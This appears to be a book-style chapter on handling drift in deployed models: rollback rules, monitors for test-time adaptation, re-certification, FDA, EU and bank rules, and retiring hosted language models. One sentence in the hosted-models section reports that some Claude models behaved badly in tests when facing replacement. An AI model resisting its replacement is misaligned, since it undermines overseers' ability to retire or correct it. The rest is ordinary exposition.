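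The system rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the incoming data are corrupted. After corruption, it blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row have clean inputs or a time limit expires.

The final decision depends only on cases that exactly one of the two models gets right. Suppose the new model corrects 60 of the old model's mistakes and makes 40 mistakes that the old model did not. Then

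z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2

The system keeps the new model if z is at least 1. It would keep a model that was no better than the old one about 16% of the time.

On average, these safeguards did not improve the overall score. When each retraining was penalized as much as one error, removing the staged release improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. In the test with subtle corruption, the system rolled back a model after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but simply retraining still gave better results. However, the scores count every error equally, and a hospital may accept slower improvement to avoid a release that misses many cases of sepsis.

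### Models that adapt during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, based only on the inputs it receives. One method, TENT, adjusts the model after each batch so that its predictions become more confident. This can help under covariate shift, such as when photographs become grainier, but not under pure concept drift.

TENT can also ruin a model, because a classifier that labels every photograph "dog" with 100% confidence meets its objective perfectly. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) made TENT's adjustments too large, and after a few steps the model gave every image the same label. Anyone who used confidence as a sign of accuracy would have missed the failure.

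Their monitor adapts the label-free alarm of Amoukou and colleagues, described earlier, to a model that keeps changing. It flags answers the model is uncertain about, rather than training a second model to find likely errors. TENT makes the model more confident over time, so a fixed uncertainty threshold would flag fewer and fewer errors. After each adjustment, the monitor therefore runs the current model on 1,000 labelled cases from before release and resets the threshold to the value that best separates wrong answers from right ones.

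The alarm sounded within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested on heavily distorted images. It stayed silent on unchanged images and on satellite photographs where the error remained within the limit, and it detected the collapsed model soon after the model's error passed the limit. For methods that adapt only a model's last layer, uncertainty worked poorly, and the distance from an input to the nearest class centre worked better. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if false flags increase by no more than the number of errors the monitor misses, which a team can check only with new labels. Pure concept drift would not trigger the alarm.

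Constant adaptation can also have a high cost. On tissue slides from different hospitals, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* reports that constant adaptation had a cost of 58 units and breached the error limit three times. Scheduled retraining had a cost of 41.5 units and nine breaches. The paper's own system, which chose a repair each time, had a cost of 24.6 units and no breaches.

### What an update can break

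Retraining can teach a model the effects of its own past predictions. In the earlier example of a hospital alert, 40 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without extra care, but only 20 did. A model retrained on those records learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If that is below the alert threshold, similar patients are no longer flagged, staff stop giving them extra care, and 40 in 100 deteriorate. The hospital therefore needs to record who received extra care and account for it in training.

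An update can also erase knowledge that is still valid. In Dasari's test on loan data, a model that learned from every case was 71.5% accurate without full retraining and 70.2% accurate with scheduled full retraining. Dasari attributes the small loss to retraining on a short stretch of recent data, which briefly erased what the model had learned. Including older cases reduces this risk, as it did for language models, but it slows learning where the right answers have changed.

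Finally, a more accurate model can fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. If the comparison with 60 corrected and 40 new mistakes covered 1,000 cases, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, but 40 people received wrong answers where the old model would have been right. Similarly, the updated readmission model was less sensitive and missed patients the original would have flagged. Before a full release, a team can list the cases that only the new model gets wrong, have a specialist read them, and check whether they are concentrated in one group or involve the most harmful kind of error.

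## When to re-certify a model and when to retire it

After a model is repaired, someone still has to decide whether it may stay in use. Re-certification is that formal decision, made for a stated purpose and based on current evidence. It can end in full approval, approval for fewer uses, or retirement. The decision is easier to make fairly if the people who released the model wrote down in advance what would count as good enough.

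### What to fix before release

Suppose a hospital wants a score that predicts whether a patient will need a blood transfusion during planned surgery. If the risk is 10% or more, staff will reserve blood in advance. At present they use a list of operations for which they always reserve it. Staff know the outcome the same day, and reserving blood doesn't change how much a patient bleeds, so the label delays and feedback effects described earlier do not arise. The release decision might contain these entries:

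| Item | Entry for the blood score |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Deciding whether to reserve blood for adults having planned surgery in six named departments |
| Performance floor | Flags at least 75% of patients who need blood, and has a higher net benefit than the list |
| Monitoring plan | Compare predictions with transfusions every quarter, for the whole hospital and by department |
| Review date | 12 months after release, when approval ends unless the committee renews it |
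| Events that force an early review | A missed floor, a new department, new laboratory equipment, a new version of the score, or a serious incident |

The performance floor is the lowest performance at which the model may stay in use. A sensible way to set it is to ask what staff would do without the model. Net benefit, a standard measure in medical statistics, allows that comparison:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)

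Here p is the risk at which staff act. With p at 10%, the hospital accepts nine needless reservations to cover one patient who needs blood, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. In 3,000 operations before release, 180 patients needed blood. The score flagged 600 patients, including 153 of the 180, for a net benefit of 153 − 447/9, or about 103. The list flagged 900 patients, including 144 of the 180, for a net benefit of 60. If the score's net benefit falls below the list's, the hospital is better off using the list.

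The 75% minimum is there because a score that raises few false alarms can have a good net benefit overall and still miss most of the patients in one department.

Named people also need the authority to act. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the tool on the spot, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. For the blood score, any surgeon could override a prediction and the head of the blood bank could suspend the score, but only the committee could restore it. Suspending a tool should be easy, because a mistaken suspension does little harm if the fallback works.

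### Expiry dates or approval until an alarm

Approval can end on a fixed date unless someone renews it, or it can last until monitoring raises an alarm. The two differ most when a team lacks the evidence to show that its model meets the required minimum. With an expiry date, the team has to stop using the model once that date passes, whereas open-ended approval lets it continue.

An expiry date forces a review, which can catch harmful drift that alarms miss, especially when outcomes are late or few. Suppose an organisation runs 100 models, harmful drift affects 20 of them each year, and the alarms catch 14. Without review dates, the other six stay in use until somebody notices. With a thorough annual review, they stay in use for about six months on average after the drift begins. A review is also a chance to check whether staff still use the model for its approved purpose, which error rates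 don't show.

One argument against scheduled reviews is their cost. In this example, the organisation carries out 100 reviews a year to find six bad models. At $5,000 a review, it spends about $83,000 for each bad model found, which is cheap for a model that guides cancer treatment but expensive for one that sorts office mail. The review date is also somewhat arbitrary, since a model can fail the week after its review or, like the Hong Kong intensive-care model, rank patients well for years. Reviewers who expect to renew every model may also stop looking closely.

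A high-stakes model is better protected by a scheduled review and a monitoring alarm that can bring the review forward than by either alone. The review needs newly labelled cases, because repeating the monitor's calculations would miss the same problems. A British draft guideline would take a step towards expiry dates by giving five AI tools for prostate imaging a two-year trial instead of full adoption (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*).

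The right interval between reviews depends on how quickly the model might fall to its performance floor and how quickly evidence arrives. A model that starts 4 points above its floor and is forecast to lose 2 points a year would reach it after two years, so a review after one year leaves time to respond. If the review needs 600 labels and staff produce 100 a month, a review after three months would have only half the labels it needs.

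Some evidence supports an early first review. *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (American Hospital Association, 2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This figure probably overstates how early problems appear, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The most common causes of recall were diagnostic or measurement errors, which may have been present from the start rather than caused by drift.

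### American rules for medical devices

A company that wants to make a significant change to a medical device in the United States normally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This discourages retraining, since each new version could require another submission. Under the FDA's final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

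Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list what the plan should cover for each change, including what triggers retraining, what results a new version must achieve, how to monitor it in use, and when to roll it back. A plan could cover retraining a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, for example, but not adding a new kind of prediction.

The company checks whether the plan covers the change and whether the change followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria. If so, the company records the change and releases the new version. If not, it checks the FDA's ordinary rules on modifications, which will usually require a new submission. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the policy, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Retraining made the system 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, as its plan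 allowed, so the company didn't need a new submission. It did need one to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't cover that change.

Only a modification starts this process, so an unmodified device can lose accuracy for years without triggering it. The plan may commit the company to monitoring and retraining, and the company still has general duties to report serious injuries and correct unsafe devices, but neither amounts to a new decision on whether the unchanged device is still good enough.

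Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of those 43 plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One reason may be that the first final guidance came out only in December 2024. The plans are also optional, and a company that never intends to retrain its model has no use for one.

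The FDA has not yet settled how to handle drift. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how organisations measure the performance of AI devices in real use, what triggers closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to a loss of performance, but stated that it proposed no policy. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association, in its reply, asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and warned that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the resources for monitoring.

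Several steps have followed since comments closed in December 2025:

- In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which asks for views on monitoring after release, among other subjects.
- In October, the agency made final guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life a priority for the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. That guidance has been a draft since January 2025.
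- In December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards, and that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

The ECRI project could show hospitals which devices are declining. It will not by itself take any of them out of use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats drift and modification separately. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people for credit or jobs, must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check that the system still complies with the law. Among other things, the law requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy throughout that life. If drift takes a system below that level, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even though nobody has changed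 the model. If an organisation using the system has reason to think it presents a risk, the organisation must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

A system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider specified them in advance, much as under an American change plan. Drift alone does not count as a modification, but retraining the model in response to drift may.

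Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most uses the Act lists as high-risk. Certificates issued by an outside body expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and renewal requires a reassessment. National authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers the uses listed in the Act, and the later one covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore have a reason to leave an ageing model alone rather than make major changes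 to its design.

### Guidance for American banks

Until April 2026, American banks had the clearest expectation of regular review. SR 11-7, guidance from 2011, called for them to review every model at least once a year. Its replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators, sets no interval. Under the new guidance, how often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and methods, how often it changes, and the limits of the data. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

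Drift is a reason to re-certify a model even if the model itself has not changed. The guidance recommends that banks monitor whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If results stay outside a bank's own thresholds, it considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The bank decides under its own policy, but the guidance recommends criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to force a change. Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

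The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, although the consultancy KPMG (2026) notes that the regulators plan to request information about them.

| Rules | Trigger for a new review | Who decides | Does drift alone count? |
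|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | A change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests | The company first, then the FDA | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A substantial modification, or an expiring certificate | The provider, or an outside body for some systems | Not for a new assessment, but the provider must correct a system that no longer complies |
| US bank guidance | Performance outside the bank's thresholds | The bank | Yes |

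### Hosted language models

When a company uses a language model through a provider's servers, the provider determines when the company has to review a new version. The provider retires the old version on a fixed date, even if it still works well for the company, and the company has to approve a successor or do without one.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to be general models, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice, so a customer would be unwise to count on six months.

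In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which customers can include in their review plans when they choose a model. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027. Some cloud services that resell the models set different retirement dates.

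OpenAI and Anthropic give reasons other than drift for retiring models. OpenAI says it retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones. A company email, which a user posted as *Deprecation notice*, adds that OpenAI wants to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Anthropic needs the computing capacity for new models. It explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number it offers. It also lists drawbacks of retiring models: users lose models they value, researchers lose access to them, and in tests some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement.

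Both companies advise customers to test the replacement before they switch. The number of test cases needed depends on whether both models run on the same cases. Suppose a team will accept a successor that is at most 2 percentage points less accurate, and the two models are equally accurate. If the team runs both on the same cases, and exactly one model is right in 8% of them, it needs about 1,240 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the successor is acceptable. If it uses separate cases for each model, and both are 90% accurate, it needs about 2,780 per model for the same chance.

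Labelling 1,240 new cases within 60 days leaves little time for anything else, so the team needs a labelled set ready before the notice arrives. It also needs to keep that set outside the provider's systems. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them as well.

The replacement model may also lack features that the old set-up relied on. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the models they were built on, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job through its self-service platform. Anthropic's newer models reject custom values for temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. A team that relied on either feature has to approve a different system rather than a new version of the same one.

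### Four tests for retirement

A provider can withdraw a hosted model that still works well. An organisation that controls its own model can use evidence to decide when to retire it, and any one of four findings is a good reason to do so.

**Repairs cannot bring the model back to its performance floor.** The team has tried the suitable repairs, and the model still falls below the floor on recent cases not used in those repairs. Setting a limit in advance, such as two attempts or 90 days, prevents the team from repairing the model indefinitely while its errors affect patients or customers. The fallback should handle the cases during that time.

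One reason to consider retiring a model is that nobody can measure its performance any longer. A clinic may stop recording the outcome, or a lender may approve only applicants its model scores highly and so never learn how the others would have repaid. The model may still be accurate, so retiring it could mean losing a useful tool. For low-stakes uses, a team might keep the model and collect a small labelled sample to check it. If an error could seriously harm someone and no sample is possible, keeping the model means relying on old results that may no longer hold.

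**The task has changed.** A model may still predict its original target accurately after that target has stopped mattering. If a hospital replaces a drug, a model that predicts the old drug's side effects is no longer useful, however high its AUROC. Retraining on recent records cannot fix this, because the model needs a new target and therefore a new approval.

**One reason to retire a model is that a replacement performs better on current data.** The comparison must use recent cases that neither model trained on and show separate results for important groups. The gain must also cover the cost of switching. The model in the earlier example makes 100,000 decisions a month, and each error costs $5. A replacement with an error rate 1 percentage point lower would save $5,000 a month. If switching costs $60,000, the replacement has to stay in use for more than a year to be worthwhile.

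Age is not on this list because an old model that meets its performance floor on current cases has better evidence behind it than a new one tested only in the laboratory.

### An orderly withdrawal

Retiring a model starts with finding everyone who depends on it. Other software may use its scores without the owner's knowledge, and a spreadsheet in another department may contain its thresholds. Anthropic's customers can export their usage by model and access key. Requests to a retired model fail, so a program that was overlooked stops working on the retirement date.

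If there is a replacement, both models should run on the same live cases for a while. Only one should guide decisions, so that staff do not receive conflicting advice. Specialists can then read the cases where the models disagree. These are far fewer than the total and include every case that switching models would change. If staff prevent some of the predicted events, the feedback effect described earlier makes the comparison unfair to the old model, because staff acted on all of its warnings but only some of the new model's.

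The team needs a fallback ready before the switch, even if the replacement did well in testing. Staff who have relied on a score for five years may no longer know the rule it replaced. A short planned shutdown on a quiet day shows whether they can manage without the score and which programs break. The team should also keep the old model available for a fixed period in case the replacement fails, unless the old model is unsafe.

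A patient may ask about a decision years later, so the team should keep the model file, its thresholds, the dates each version was in use, the monitoring results and the reasons for retirement. It should also keep the inputs and output for each decision, as far as privacy law allows. Customers of a hosted model cannot keep the model file. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, but that does not let customers run them. One exception is Claude Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paid users of its chat service can still use the model and that others can request access. Customers of other hosted models need to save the prompts, settings and answers themselves.

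Users need to know when a model will be retired, why, what will replace it and, though this is easy to neglect, how the new model's results differ. If the old model scored high-risk patients above 70 and the new one scores the same patients above 40, a nurse who still waits for a score of 70 will miss many of them.

### From alarm to decision

The hospital began using its blood score in January. In July, a vascular surgery department moved in from another hospital. A new department was on the list of events that require an early review, but nobody told the committee, and staff began using the score for the new patients too.

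At the quarterly check on 1 October, the score had flagged only 142 of the 222 patients who needed blood since July, or 64%. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be as high as about 70%, which is still below the 75% floor. The head of the blood bank suspended the score the same day, and staff went back to the list. An analyst found no missing inputs and no change of software, then separated the results by department:

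| | Operations | Needed blood | Flagged by score | Flagged by list | Net benefit, score | Net benefit, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six departments | 2,700 | 162 | 130 (80%) | 128 (79%) | 84 | 52 |
| Vascular surgery | 300 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 60 (100%) | 10 | 33 |
| All | 3,000 | 222 | 142 (64%) | 188 (85%) | 94 | 86 |

In vascular surgery, where the list reserves blood for every patient, the score performed much worse than the list. The score's training data included no vascular operations. Its overall net benefit was still higher than the list's, so a floor based on net benefit alone would not have revealed this problem.

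The committee met a week later and chose from four options. It decided to use the score in the original six departments and the list in vascular surgery. This combination would have flagged 190 of the 222 patients, with a net benefit of 118. Keeping the score everywhere would have breached the floor, and dropping it everywhere would have given up its clear advantage in the original departments. Retraining it for vascular surgery would have had to rely on only 60 transfusions.

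The committee did not yet renew the approval, however. The score had flagged 80% of the patients who needed blood in the original departments, but with only 162 such patients, the true figure could be as low as 74%. Re-certification requires evidence that a model is above its floor, and the absence of an alarm does not provide it. The committee therefore gave provisional approval for three months and arranged a second look. It used a stricter 97.5% limit at each look to keep the chance of wrongly passing the score to at most 5%.

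By January, the score had flagged 262 of 324 patients in the original departments, or 81%, and the lower limit had risen to about 77%. The score's net benefit also remained above the list's. The committee re-certified the score for those departments for another 12 months and retired it from vascular surgery. A new version for vascular patients would need its own test against the same floor. If the score were a commercial product, the hospital could still restrict its use like this, but only the manufacturer could retrain it, and the retrained version might need a new FDA submission.

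The committee also changed the hospital's procedure for opening a department, which now requires a signature from the owner of every model in use there. A review in July could have prevented the hospital from using the score in vascular surgery, where it later missed 48 patients who needed blood.
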